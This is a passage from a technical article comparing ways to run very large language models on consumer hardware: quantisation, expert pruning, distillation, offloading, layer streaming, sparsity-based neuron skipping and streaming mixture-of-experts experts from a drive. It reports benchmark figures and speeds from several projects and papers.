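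The same methods badly damaged another large MoE model, MiniMax M2.5. Even some of its 4-bit versions scored far below the original. Marie does not know why, and concludes that no rule of thumb about the number of bits is safe for every model.

### Long answers

Most tests of quantised models use short answers, partly because long ones take so much time to generate, and this can hide serious damage. Chen and colleagues used several methods to compress the experts of a 30B MoE model to an average of 2 bits. With one method, MxMoE, the average score on five multiple-choice tests fell only from 75.9% to 72.8%. These tests only check which of the given answers the model assigns the highest probability, so it never has to write anything. On competition maths problems, where the model had to write out solutions, its score fell from 95.4% to 15.6%, and its score for calling tools fell by half.

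Chen and colleagues' own method kept the maths score at 90.2%, although it did slightly worse than MxMoE on the multiple-choice tests. Which of two methods ranks higher can therefore depend on the test. Unsloth found something similar with two versions of MiniMax M2.5, where the smaller one did better at coding and general knowledge even though its next-token probabilities were further from the original model's.

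One reason is that errors build up, because a model writing a long solution has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF* reports that the 2-bit version picks the same next token as the original about 82% of the time, and the 1-bit version 76%. Over a hundred tokens, either version will almost certainly produce different text from the original. Different text can still be correct, so these percentages do not measure how often the answer will be wrong.

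Very low precision can also make answers longer. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 2-bit versions of Qwen3 models often repeated themselves, delayed answering or used up their token allowance. Extra tokens add a lot of time on a slow machine. Going from 4 bits to 2 halves the data read per token, but the saving disappears if the answer becomes twice as long.

### Tool calls and refusals

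An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search function or a customer database, often dozens of times in a row. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 9 to 35 billion parameters as customer-service agents. None of the final scores changed significantly at 4 bits. Gemma-4-31B, working for a telecoms company, scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits.

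In the logs, 38.3% of Gemma's calls at 4 bits were to tools it did not have, up from 19.5% at 16 bits. The final score hardly moved because the test allows ten failed calls per conversation, which gave the agent time to recover. With a limit of two, the gap between the two versions would have been 16.7 points. Qwen-3.6 models, which almost never called missing tools at 16 bits, were hardly affected. The error rate rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task. Telling the agent to diagnose and retry failed calls repaired the damage, but each retry takes a long time on a slow home computer.

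Quantisation may reduce performance more on harder tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit quantisation lowered performance by 1 to 3% on tool use but by 10 to 15% on realistic applications. But small tests of this kind can easily mislead. Hu's *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a 7B model recovered when a tool failed. The difference ranged from 50 points in favour of one version to 35 points in favour of the other, depending on the prompt.

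Quantisation may also change which requests a model refuses. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, quantisation usually weakened a model's safety training but could make refusals either rarer or more frequent. It adds that moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness. A developer's safety tests on the original model are therefore weak evidence about the safety of compressed versions that other people make.

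### Is 4 bits the practical floor?

*The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states a common view that quantisation "bottoms out at 4 bits", and that below this the errors grow until the model is useless. The paper's program, EDGE0, keeps a 35B model at 4 bits and adds a small trained adapter to recover some of the lost quality.

Small models generally perform poorly when their weights are stored in 2 bits without retraining. *ThinkBit* (2026) tested published 2-bit files of three Qwen3 models on 500 competition maths problems. The 1.7B model solved 1.0% of them, the 8B model 35.2% and the 14B model 85.2%. Retraining the models with rounded weights raised the scores to 73.0%, 92.2% and 94.8%, in smaller files. So even a small model can work at 2 bits if someone pays for more training.

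The results for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B show that some very large models work well at just under 3 bits without retraining. They probably have more redundant weights, and mixed-precision files can keep their most sensitive parts at 4 bits or more without growing much. Unsloth's reports on 1-bit models fit this pattern. It warns users not to give tools to the 1-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, which gets stuck in loops and sometimes returns nothing. But it reports that a 1-bit version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger model, scored 65.8% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and 69.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. Measuring how much the model lost would require the full version's scores, but a badly broken model could not have scored this high.

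Four bits is therefore a sensible default but not a hard limit. A carefully made 2.5- to 3-bit file of a model with several hundred billion weights will often keep most of the model's ability in maths, science and programming, though each model has to be checked, as MiniMax M2.5 shows. There is least evidence about long tasks with tools, and the 2-bit version of Dan Woods's laptop program Flash-MoE broke the model's tool calls.

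### Removing experts

Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting some of its weights. In an MoE model, the obvious candidates are experts that contribute little. REAP, a 2025 method by Lasby and colleagues, runs sample text through the model and scores each expert by multiplying the weight the router gives it by the size of its output. It then deletes the lowest-scoring experts, and the router chooses among the rest.

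turintech used this score to cut GLM-5.2 from 256 experts per layer to 108, so that it fits in the memory of a 128 GB desktop. The starting point was a 2-bit version, and the table compares both with another developer's version that keeps 128 experts. MBPP is a set of short programming exercises.

| Version of GLM-5.2 | Experts per layer | Size | MMLU | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit, all experts | 256 | 239 GB | 87.3% | 71.0% |
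| REAP-50, 3-bit | 128 | 182 GB | 62.8% | 70.8% |
| MaxMin108, 2-bit | 108 | 108 GB | 63.0% | 62.6% |

Deleting half the experts cut the model's general knowledge score by more than a quarter but barely reduced its ability to write short programs. turintech warns that the pruned model can give fluent, confident answers that are wrong.

Which experts pruning keeps depends on the sample text. turintech used ten kinds of English text and weighted them to protect whichever kind was losing most. A version pruned using only code as the sample began to repeat itself on three of five prompts about other subjects. GLM-5.2 also works in Chinese, but turintech's sample had no Chinese text, so pruning was more likely to remove the experts used for Chinese. Nobody has measured how well the pruned model still handles Chinese.

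Pruning leaves the number of experts used per token at eight, but it helps because a larger share of the remaining experts fits in memory, as in Stevens's laptop test with a half-pruned DeepSeek V4 Flash. Even so, turintech says a model of about 120B weights at 4 bits would probably score higher than its pruned GLM-5.2 and run several times faster.

Pruning and quantisation can also work together. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of reaching an average of 2 bits. Deleting some experts and keeping the others at 2 or 3 bits gave an average score of 74.5% over six tests, while keeping every expert and storing some at 1 bit gave 68.5%.

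### Distillation

Distillation trains a new, smaller model to imitate a larger one. The distilled model has its own weights and often a different design, whereas quantised and pruned files contain the original model's weights in reduced form. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned several existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples from R1's training data.

Zhao and colleagues tested one of the distilled models, a dense 32B model. At 4 bits it takes up about 20 GB, less than a tenth of the 212 GB that R1 needs at 2.7 bits. It scored 70.4% in competition maths, 62.0% in science, 56.9% in programming and 82.4% in general knowledge, about 5 to 7 points below the 2.7-bit R1 on each test. A well-equipped laptop can hold the distilled model entirely in memory but has to stream the full R1 from the drive, so R1 would score higher but run much more slowly.

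## Offloading and streaming dense models

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so keeping some of them outside the fastest memory always slows the model down. The size of the slowdown depends on where the program keeps those weights and whether it can avoid reading some of them.

### Main memory, memory mapping and streaming

The mildest form of offloading puts the layers that don't fit in graphics memory into main memory. The program can copy their weights to the GPU each time it needs them, or run those layers on the CPU. Copying is slow because the weights must cross PCIe, the connection between main memory and the graphics card.

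*PowerInfer* (Song, Mi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two options by running OPT-30B, a dense model from Meta, with a 24 GB graphics card. A program that copied the weights to the GPU spent over 99.5% of its time on transfers. llama.cpp instead has the CPU compute its own layers and send only the intermediate results to the GPU. With this method, llama.cpp took about 0.6 seconds per token, compared with 0.045 seconds on a data-centre GPU that could hold the whole model. Only 37% of the model fitted on the consumer card, and the CPU's work on the rest took up 98% of the computing time.

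This kind of offloading saves graphics memory but needs enough main memory for the rest of the model. Memory mapping removes that requirement. The program asks the operating system to treat the model's file as if it were in memory. The operating system then reads missing parts from the drive when the program uses them, and drops other parts when memory runs short. Dropping them is quick because the weights never change and the drive already has a copy. *I ran GLM-5.1 (754B, 176GB GGUF) on a 16GB RAM APU machine* reports that the 176 GB file needed only 8.34 GB of main memory with llama.cpp's memory mapping.

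The disadvantage is that the operating system has no information about which weights come next. When memory fills, it commonly drops whatever has gone unused the longest. For a dense model this is close to the worst choice, because those are the weights of the earliest layers, which the program needs again for the next token. As a result, the drive may have to reread nearly the whole file for every token, even if the model is only slightly larger than memory.

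In deliberate streaming, the program itself decides what to read and when. It can fetch the next layer while computing the current one, and it can keep a fixed set of layers in memory. This takes more programming, and the drive still limits the speed. In *GPU-NVMe-Direct*, Cortes (2026) ran Llama 3.1 70B at about 6 bits per weight on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Memory mapping followed by a copy to the GPU gave 0.03 tok/s. Having the GPU send its read commands straight to the drive gave 0.06 tok/s, or about 16 seconds per token. That matches the time a drive delivering 3.35 GB/s needs to read 80 layers of 669 MB, so better software could not have made the reads any faster.

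### One layer at a time

AirLLM, a free program that Gavin Li released in November 2023, runs large models on small graphics cards. It first splits the model into one file per layer. For each token, it then goes through these steps:

1. Load one layer's weights from the drive into graphics memory.
2. Compute the layer's output.
3. Discard the weights and keep the output.
4. Load the next layer, and continue until the last one.

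Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB at 16 bits and has 80 layers, so each layer is about 1.75 GB. A 4 GB card has room for one layer, the KV cache of a short conversation and some working space. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, but the number of layers doesn't affect the graphics memory required. Each layer is about 6.4 GB, so AirLLM's page lists the model as needing about 8 GB.

Generating each token requires reading all 140 GB of weights, which takes 28 seconds at 5 GB/s. RustyLLM, a small project that also streams models by layer, has published measurements for a 70B model on a PC with a 12 GB RTX 4070 card and 125 GB of main memory.

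| Program and setting | Where the layers are | Graphics memory used | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirLLM, 16 bits | All on the drive | 1.9 GB | 0.011 tok/s |
| RustyLLM, 4 bits | All on the drive | 2.8 GB | 0.037 tok/s |
| RustyLLM, 4 bits | 20 in graphics memory, 60 in main memory | 11.4 GB | 0.75 tok/s |

AirLLM needed 95 seconds per token, so it was loading weights at only about 1.5 GB/s. Cortes found similar rates when the CPU had to copy the data on its way to the GPU. Fetching the next layer during computation made AirLLM only 10% faster, as one would expect of a program that spends nearly all its time loading. Storing the weights in fewer bits made it up to three times faster.

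RustyLLM ran 20 times faster when it avoided the drive altogether. That took 28 GB of main memory, so someone with a mid-range graphics card and a well-equipped PC has little reason to stream a 4-bit 70B model from disk. Speed also depends on which processor computes the layers held in main memory. Cortes kept 29 layers in graphics memory and 51 in main memory, but copied those 51 to the GPU for every token and got 0.20 tok/s. The copying alone accounts for about 5.3 seconds per token. RustyLLM avoided it by computing its 60 main-memory layers on the CPU. The two tests used different machines and precisions, but the copying explains much of the gap.

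Some published speeds for layer streaming are implausibly high. The page for TLLM, a program based on AirLLM that keeps layers in memory between tokens, lists ordinary layer streaming at 0.5 to 2 tok/s for a 140 GB model on a 4 GB card. Reading the whole model from disk for each token at that rate would require 70 to 280 GB/s, many times more than any consumer drive can deliver.

Layer streaming can also be used to modify a model on a graphics card with little memory. Since September 2026, AirLLM has supported fine-tuning by streaming the original weights, which stay fixed, and training a small set of added weights. According to AirLLM's page, fine-tuning the dense Qwen3.8-27B on 512-token texts takes about 2 GB of graphics memory. As in prefill, one read of a layer serves all 512 tokens.

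### Many requests per read

*FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) made streaming weights from a drive far more productive by processing hundreds of requests together. It ran OPT-175B, whose weights occupy 325 GB at 16 bits, on a machine with a 16 GB GPU, 208 GB of main memory and a drive that read about 2 GB/s. Half the weights stayed in main memory and half on the drive.

Earlier programs finished one small batch of requests before starting the next, so they had to reload all the weights for every token of every batch. FlexGen loads a layer once and applies it to eight batches of 32 requests while loading the next layer's weights. The size of this group is limited because each request has its own KV cache. With 512-token prompts, the caches for 256 requests grow to over 600 GB, nearly twice the size of the weights, and most of this has to go on the drive too. FlexGen uses linear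 programming, a standard optimisation method, to calculate how much of the weights and caches to keep in each type of memory.

Reading half the weights takes about 81 seconds. A program that generates one token per pass therefore cannot exceed 0.012 tok/s, and the two earlier programs that Sheng and colleagues tested reached 0.01. FlexGen reached 0.69 tok/s. It could have reached about 3 tok/s if it had only needed to read weights, but it also spent time moving the caches. Compressing the weights and caches to 4 bits let everything fit in main memory, and the speed rose to 1.12 tok/s with 144 requests.

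These speeds are totals across all requests. In the test with 256 requests, FlexGen generated 32 tokens for each, and the whole job took about 12,000 seconds, so each user would have waited more than three hours for about 24 words.

A person chatting sends one request at a time, so FlexGen's method doesn't help. It suits work on many separate texts, such as summarising a few hundred documents overnight. Sheng and colleagues used it to run a 30B model on seven parts of HELM, a large collection of tests for language models, in 21 hours.

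### Reading only the neurons that matter

In *LLM in a flash*, Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2023) sped up a single conversation with a model kept in flash storage by reading only the weights that affect the current token.

This works because some neurons in a feed-forward network can add nothing to its output for a given input. The network's first matrix turns the input into a longer list of numbers, an activation function adjusts each number, and a second matrix combines them into the output. Each number in the list belongs to a neuron, which has one set of weights in each matrix. ReLU, an activation function common in older models, replaces negative numbers with zero. If four neurons produce 2.1, −0.4, −1.3 and −0.2, ReLU turns these into 2.1, 0, 0 and 0. The last three neurons add nothing to the output, so the program could have skipped their weights without changing the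 result.

The share of zeros, called activation sparsity, is 97% in the feed-forward networks of OPT-6.7B, the main model in Apple's tests. The attention weights have no such zeros to exploit, so Apple's program keeps them in memory throughout.

#### The cost of reading from flash

Alizadeh and colleagues divide the time for each token into reading from flash, organising the new weights in memory, and computing. The delay before each read makes small reads costly:

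time for one read = initial delay + bytes ÷ transfer rate

A MacBook with an M1 Max chip read a single large block at over 6 GB/s, but small scattered reads were much slower. The program therefore runs 32 reads in parallel and makes each one larger where possible. Sometimes reading a large block and throwing part of it away is faster than reading only the necessary pieces.

#### Prediction, windowing and bundling

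The program has to identify which neurons will be zero before it reads their weights. Each layer therefore has a small extra network, the predictor, which uses the output of the layer's attention part to predict which neurons will be active. Training one predictor took four hours on a data-centre GPU. The predictors' mistakes are mostly about neurons whose values are close to zero. Scores on three tests of reasoning and common sense changed by at most half a point.

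Windowing saves more reading by keeping the neurons that the last few tokens used. Suppose that k successive tokens together use s(k) gigabytes of neurons. The program keeps about that much in memory, and for the next token it reads only

s(k + 1) − s(k)

Neighbouring tokens use many of the same neurons, so this difference shrinks as k grows. A longer window therefore requires less reading but more memory.

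Row-column bundling makes each read larger. A neuron's weights form a column of one feed-forward matrix and a row of the other, and model files normally store these far apart. Apple's program stores them side by side and reads both at once, which increases each read from 8 KB to 16 KB in OPT-6.7B at 16 bits. The researchers also tried storing neurons next to the ones that most often fire with them. This failed because a few very active neurons were the best match for many others, so the program loaded them repeatedly.

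The table shows what each step contributed for OPT-6.7B on the M1 Max.

| Method | Weights in memory | Read per token | Reading rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole model | 0 GB | 13.4 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 2.20 s |
| Keep half in memory | 6.7 GB | 6.7 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 1.09 s |
| Add prediction | 4.8 GB | 0.9 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 0.74 s |
| Add windowing | 6.5 GB | 0.2 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 0.16 s |
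| Add bundling | 6.5 GB | 0.2 GB | 2.25 GB/s | 0.09 s |

Prediction cut the data read by 87% but the reading time by only a third, because the drive was much slower at small reads. Bundling then recovered part of the lost speed.

#### Speed-ups and limits

The tests covered five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on an M1 Max, an M2 Ultra and a Linux PC with an NVIDIA RTX 4090. The times below are per token and include computation. The Falcon and Llama 2 models had been retrained to produce more zeros.

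| Model | Processor | Whole model read | Half kept in memory | Apple's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | CPU | 3.18 s | | 0.67 s |
| OPT-6.7B | M1 Max GPU | 2.39 s | | 0.57 s |
| OPT-6.7B | M2 Ultra GPU | 2.27 s | | 0.31 s |
| OPT-6.7B | RTX 4090 | 2.22 s | | 0.08 s |
| Falcon 7B | CPU | 3.10 s | 1.95 s | 0.71 s |
| Persimmon 8B | CPU | 3.81 s | 2.50 s | 1.04 s |
| Llama 2 7B | CPU | 3.10 s | 1.90 s | 0.99 s |
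| Phi-2 2.7B | CPU | 1.29 s | 0.71 s | 0.55 s |

Alizadeh and colleagues report speedups over naive loading of 4 to 5 times on a CPU and 20 to 25 times on a GPU. The GPU speedup is larger because the RTX 4090 needed only 0.02 seconds for the computation, so with naive loading almost all the time went on reading weights. But naive loading rereads the whole model for every token, which makes it a weak baseline when half the model fits in memory. Compared with keeping that half in memory, Apple's method was 1.3 to 2.8 times as fast on the four models for which the paper gives both figures.

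The method runs models up to about twice the size of the available memory. The attention weights alone take up a third of the space in these models, so even if the feed-forward networks needed no memory, the limit would be three times the available memory.

Quantisation can save as much memory by simpler means. At 4 bits, OPT-6.7B takes up about 3.4 GB, half the memory that Apple's tests allowed for it, so it needs no streaming. The two methods can be combined for larger models, but 4-bit bundles are a quarter the size of 16-bit ones, which worsens the problem of small reads. Streaming also used more energy per token, because the machine drew less power than with a dense model of similar size but drew it for longer.

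### Newer models have few zeros

Most later dense models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use SwiGLU instead of ReLU. SwiGLU's outputs are often small but rarely exactly zero, so skipping a neuron usually changes the result a little. Song and colleagues found that a program could skip 43% of the neurons in Llama 2 13B and 53% in Yi-34B with less than a 1% effect on how well the model predicts text. In OPT-30B, 97% of the neurons had outputs of exactly zero.

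Lower sparsity makes streaming much slower. If feed-forward networks make up two thirds of a 4-bit 70B model, they take up about 23 GB. At 97% sparsity, generating a token requires reading about 0.7 GB of them, which would take 0.14 seconds on a 5 GB/s drive. At 50% sparsity, it requires about 12 GB, which would take 2.3 seconds. Windowing would reduce both times and the slowness of small reads would increase them, but a SwiGLU model would still be many times slower than one with 97% sparsity.

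### Hot and cold neurons

PowerInfer, built by Song and colleagues, uses activation sparsity to divide a model between graphics memory and main memory. In OPT-30B, 17% of the neurons account for 80% of activations. PowerInfer puts these "hot" neurons in graphics memory and leaves the "cold" ones in main memory, where the CPU computes the few that are active for each token. The hot neurons are largely the same from task to task, so the program can choose them once, in advance. Small predictors, like those in Apple's method, find the active neurons and add about 7% to the size of the model.

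The table compares PowerInfer with llama.cpp on the same PCs. The first two rows are from a PC with an RTX 4090 and the last from a cheaper one with an RTX 2080 Ti.

| Model | Activation function | llama.cpp | PowerInfer | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | ReLU | 1.1 tok/s | 12.0 tok/s | 10.9 times |
| Yi-34B | SwiGLU | 1.0 tok/s | 1.7 tok/s | 1.7 times |
| Llama 2 13B | SwiGLU | 2.1 tok/s | 3.1 tok/s | 1.5 times |

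Models that use SwiGLU lose most of the benefit. They have fewer neurons to skip, and their activations are spread more evenly. In Llama 2 70B, 75% of the neurons account for 80% of activations, so there is hardly a small group of frequently active neurons to put on the GPU. The tokens of a long prompt together activate nearly all the neurons of any model, so PowerInfer switches to ordinary dense computation for prefill.

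*PowerInfer-2* (Xue, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a phone version that adds streaming from flash. It groups neurons into clusters. The phone's AI accelerator computes the clusters in which most neurons are active, and the CPU computes the others. The program reads some clusters from flash while computing others, and it caches the ones it has used. It ran a 47B model at 11.68 tok/s on a smartphone. At 4 bits, using all 47 billion weights at that speed would take about 274 GB/s of memory bandwidth, well beyond any current phone, so the program must have skipped most of them. The model was a version of Mixtral, an MoE model, retrained to have more zeros, so the result doesn't show that a phone can run an ordinary dense model of this size.

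### Attempts to make the method work again

One solution is for developers to restore the zeros by replacing a model's activation function with ReLU or something similar and training it further. *Make LLM Inference Affordable to Everyone* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models reached 70 to 90% sparsity with less than 1% loss of accuracy. Song and colleagues measured similar sparsity, 70 to 82%, in Llama 2 models with a ReLU-based function. But someone has to pay for the extra training for each new model, and most home users cannot do it themselves.

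*Scaling Up On-Device LLMs via Active-Weight Swapping Between DRAM and Flash* (2025) describes ActiveFlow, a program that works on models without ReLU. It ignores the smallest activations, even when they are nonzero, and trains the model to imitate its own full version to recover some of the lost quality. While computing one layer, it predicts which weights the next few layers will need and starts loading them. Once the actual activations are known, it reads any weights it missed. This improves the timing of the reads, but a model that needs half its neurons for each token must still keep their weights in memory or read them from flash.

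In *Efficient, VRAM-Constrained xLM Inference on Clients*, Ukarande, Shekhar and colleagues at NVIDIA return to offloading all the weights to main memory. They write that PowerInfer's success depends on activation functions found in older models. Their program doesn't skip any weights. Based on the measured speeds of the PC's CPU, GPU and PCIe connection, it keeps each part of a layer on the GPU, copies it there before it's needed or runs it on the CPU. On a high-end desktop with one user, it generated text 3.7 times as fast as their baseline on average. The method only works if the whole model fits in main memory.

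MoE models avoid much of the difficulty because their developers build in sparsity. The program does not have to guess which weights will matter. Small reads are also much less of a problem, because one expert in GLM-5.2 is more than a thousand times as large as a bundled neuron in OPT-6.7B, which takes up 16 KB.

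## Streaming the experts of a mixture-of-experts model

Programs such as colibrì stream MoE models by keeping the weights used for every token in memory and reading experts from the drive as the router selects them.

### What stays in memory

Qwen3.5-397B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 60 layers with 512 routed experts each. For each token, every layer uses 10 routed experts picked by the router and one shared expert, according to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team. The 30,720 routed experts hold about 387 billion of the 397 billion weights. The other 10 billion weights are mostly in the attention parts, the shared experts and the vocabulary tables, and take up about 5.5 GB at a little over 4 bits each.

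Each token needs 600 of the routed experts, or 2%, which take up about 4.2 GB at 4 bits. If the program also left the 5.5 GB of weights outside the routed experts on the drive, it would have to reread nearly all of them for every token, more than doubling the amount read. Almost any recent laptop can keep those 5.5 GB in memory instead.

### One token through one layer

*DeepInfer-Mac* (Li, 2026) describes a program that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. The model has 748B weights in 40 layers, and each token uses six of the 384 routed experts in each layer. Li's compressed version takes up 362 GB on the drive, including 123 GB of lookup tables from which each token needs only a few rows. About 8 GB of weights stay in memory.

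In each layer, the program goes through these steps:

1. The GPU runs the attention part, using weights already in memory.
2. The router scores all 384 experts and selects six.
3. The program checks which of the six are in its expert cache.
4. It requests the missing experts from the drive, all at the same time.
5. The GPU computes the cached experts while the reads are under way, and the others once they have arrived.
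6. The GPU multiplies each expert's output by a weight based on the router's score, adds up the results and the shared expert's output, and passes the sum to the next layer.

A token may therefore have to wait for the drive 40 times, once in each layer.

Li's converter writes each expert as one continuous block of 12 to 20 MB, in the layout the GPU needs. The program reads the block from the drive directly into memory the GPU uses, so it does not have to copy or unpack anything.

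The cache also has to avoid overwriting an expert that the GPU still needs. The GPU works through a queue of tasks, so it may still be using one layer's experts when the rest of the program has moved on to the next layer. Li's program locks those experts until the GPU has finished with them. When it needs space, it replaces the unlocked expert that has gone unused the longest.

With all six experts in use, the program generated 0.21 to 0.72 tokens per second, and memory use peaked at about 18 GB in Li's samples. A prompt of 3,764 tokens took 309 seconds to process. Li stored the experts at 2 to 4 bits per weight and did not measure how much this reduced quality.

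### Experts in main memory

Many people already run MoE models with the experts in main memory, rather than in graphics memory or on the drive. Debian's manual page for llama.cpp lists an option that leaves all the experts with the CPU and another that does so for a chosen number of layers. The GPU computes attention, and the CPU computes the selected experts. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) describes the same division of work for models of up to a trillion weights on a single machine.

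Keeping the experts in main memory is much faster than streaming them from the drive. The 4.2 GB of experts that Qwen3.5-397B needs per token take 0.04 seconds to read from memory at a gaming desktop's 96 GB/s, and 0.85 seconds from a drive that delivers 5 GB/s. But the machine needs enough main memory for every expert, which for this model means 217 GB at 4 bits. *FlashMoE* (2026), a paper about a system unrelated to Woods's Flash-MoE, says its system moves experts to the drive because small devices don't have enough main memory for models of hundreds of gigabytes.

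If the experts do not fit in main memory, llama.cpp falls back on memory mapping and also ends up reading from the drive.

### Flash-MoE on a 48 GB MacBook Pro

Dan Woods's Flash-MoE attracted wide attention in March 2026 by running Qwen3.5-397B on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 48 GB of memory. Woods took the idea of reading only the necessary weights from Apple's "LLM in a flash". The project's README, *flash-moe*, lists these speeds:

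| Version | Size on the drive | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit experts, earlier version | 209 GB | 3.90 tok/s |
| 4-bit experts, faster arithmetic | 209 GB | 4.36 tok/s |
| 2-bit experts | 120 GB | 5.74 tok/s |
| 2-bit experts, fastest single token | 120 GB | 7.05 tok/s |

*Flashchat*, a modified copy of the project, puts the expert files at about 218 GB, more than the supposed size of the whole model. The two figures probably use different units. At 4.5 bits per weight, all the experts come to 217 GB and the whole model to about 223 GB, or about 208 binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than ordinary ones.

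Woods's program uses only four routed experts per layer, not the ten that the model normally uses. At 6.75 MB each, they add up to

4 experts × 6.75 MB × 60 layers = 1,620 MB

or about 1.6 GB per token. The program has no expert cache of its own. It leaves caching to macOS, which keeps recently read parts of files in whatever memory is free, about 35 GB on this machine. That is enough for only about 16% of the experts, but it supplied about 71% of the requests, so successive tokens must reuse many of the same experts. Removing an earlier cache that Woods had built into the program made it 38% faster.

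The computer then has to read about 0.47 GB from the drive for each token. At the measured speed of 17.5 GB/s reported in the README, this would take 27 milliseconds. That speed is doubtful, since Apple advertises at most 14.5 GB/s for its newer M5 machines, and part of the test file may already have been in memory. At 8 GB/s, the reads would take about 59 milliseconds.

The README's timings show a longer wait. Each layer took 4.28 milliseconds on average, including 2.41 to fetch experts. Over 60 layers, that comes to 257 milliseconds per token, including 145 for fetching. The total matches the earlier version's 3.90 tok/s. Copying cached experts within memory probably accounts for much of the difference. A high hit rate therefore saves less time here than in the simple formula, which assumes cached weights take no time to fetch.

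The project's headline figure of 5.5 GB in memory can also mislead. The program itself needs only about 6 GB, but its speed depends on the 35 GB that macOS uses for caching. On a 16 GB laptop with an equally fast drive, the program would run but have to read far more data from the drive.

According to the README, reading from the drive and computing on the GPU cannot usefully overlap on Apple's chips, because both use the same memory controller. When Woods requested experts early, the GPU slowed enough to cancel the gain. This may not hold for every Mac. On Li's M4 MacBook Air, computing cached experts during the reads raised the overall speed from 0.77 to 0.92 tok/s, although the typical test ran only 3% faster. Li's program spends far more of its time waiting for the drive, so slowing the GPU a little matters less.

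### Why other accounts give higher speeds

Most of the higher reported speeds are for the 2-bit version. Willison (2026), in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*, first reported more than 5.5 tok/s for it and later added 4.36 tok/s for the 4-bit version. Macinchem's *Running Qwen3.5-397B on a M3 MacBook Pro* cites 5.74 tok/s from the project's paper, also for the 2-bit version.

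The state of the cache explains some of the remaining difference. *Flash-MoE Implementation Proposal* (Atlas, 2026) lists early 4-bit speeds of 4.80 tok/s with a warm cache, when many of the experts were already in memory, and 2.83 tok/s with a cold one. The later figure of 4.36 tok/s lies between them. Newer hardware also helps. *Your SSD Is the New GPU* (InsiderLLM, 2026) mentions a user who reached 6.55 tok/s on an M5 Pro.

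### Four experts instead of ten

Using four experts per layer instead of ten cuts the amount of expert data read by 60%. If fetching ten took two and a half times as long as fetching four, the 4-bit version would generate a little over 2 tok/s with ten. The real speed would probably be lower, because the GPU would also have more experts to compute and the lower-ranked experts are less likely to be in the cache.

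Woods reported that the model could use four experts instead of ten with "no quality degradation", and that quality fell most at three. Willison found the description of the tests "quite thin". In the Hacker News thread *Flash-MoE*, one critic called the reduction "particularly misleading", and another said that combining it with 2-bit weights produced "a fairly different model".

#### How dropping experts changes a layer

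Removing experts has a side effect besides losing their contributions. The router gives each expert a score p, and most programs turn the scores of the selected experts into weights that add up to 1:

weight of an expert = its p ÷ the sum of p over the selected experts

Suppose a model normally uses four experts with scores of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Dividing each score by their total gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the program keeps only the first two experts, their weights become 0.57 and 0.43. Each then contributes 43% more than it did in training, which can disturb the layers that follow.

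*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Chen and Yao, 2026) separates the two effects. Its method runs fewer experts but still divides their router scores by the sum of the scores in a larger set, such as one the size used in training. In the example, the two remaining experts would keep their weights of 0.4 and 0.3. The correction takes almost no time because the router scores every expert anyway.

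They tested it on Qwen3.5-397B, the model that Woods used, with 2,000 questions from MMLU and 500 primary-school maths problems from GSM8K.

| Experts used | Experts in the sum | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 89.45% | 96.6% |
| 8 | 8 | 89.60% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 87.35% | 92.4% |
| 5 | 10 | 88.90% | 95.8% |

Halving the experts in the usual way lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points and the GSM8K score by 4.2. The correction recovered most of the loss and reduced the share of maths answers that ran out of space before reaching a result from 7.0% to 1.6%. With eight experts, the MMLU score did not fall but the GSM8K score dropped by 2 points, so a quick check with multiple-choice questions like MMLU's could miss real damage.

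Chen and Yao did not test four experts on this model. If Woods's program adjusts the weights in the usual way, its losses are probably larger than those in the table for five experts. On a related 35B model that normally uses eight experts, using only four lowered the MMLU score by 4.65 points and the GSM8K score by 6.6 without the correction, and lowered each by less than 1 point with it.

#### Evidence from other models

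The effect of using fewer experts varies a good deal between models. In *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite with fewer than its usual six experts. Using an average of 3.3 experts per layer lowered its score by less than 1%, and using two lowered it by about 7.5%. Random guessing would have scored about 36 out of 100 on these tests, so the loss of real ability with two experts was larger than 7.5%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite did best with more experts in its early layers, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 did best with more in its later layers.

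Older and smaller models can lose much more. In *MoBiLE* (2025), halving the number of experts lowered two small models' scores on maths and programming tests by 1.8% to 14.4%.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, found a different kind of loss when models tried each problem many times. Across five models, using half the experts barely changed accuracy when the model gave one answer to each problem. But when two of the models tried each problem up to 64 times, using about half the experts substantially lowered the chance that at least one attempt was right, apparently because the attempts were less varied. The two tests had fewer than 200 problems each, so the researchers could easily have missed a loss of 2 to 4 points in single-answer accuracy.

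#### Is it still the same model?

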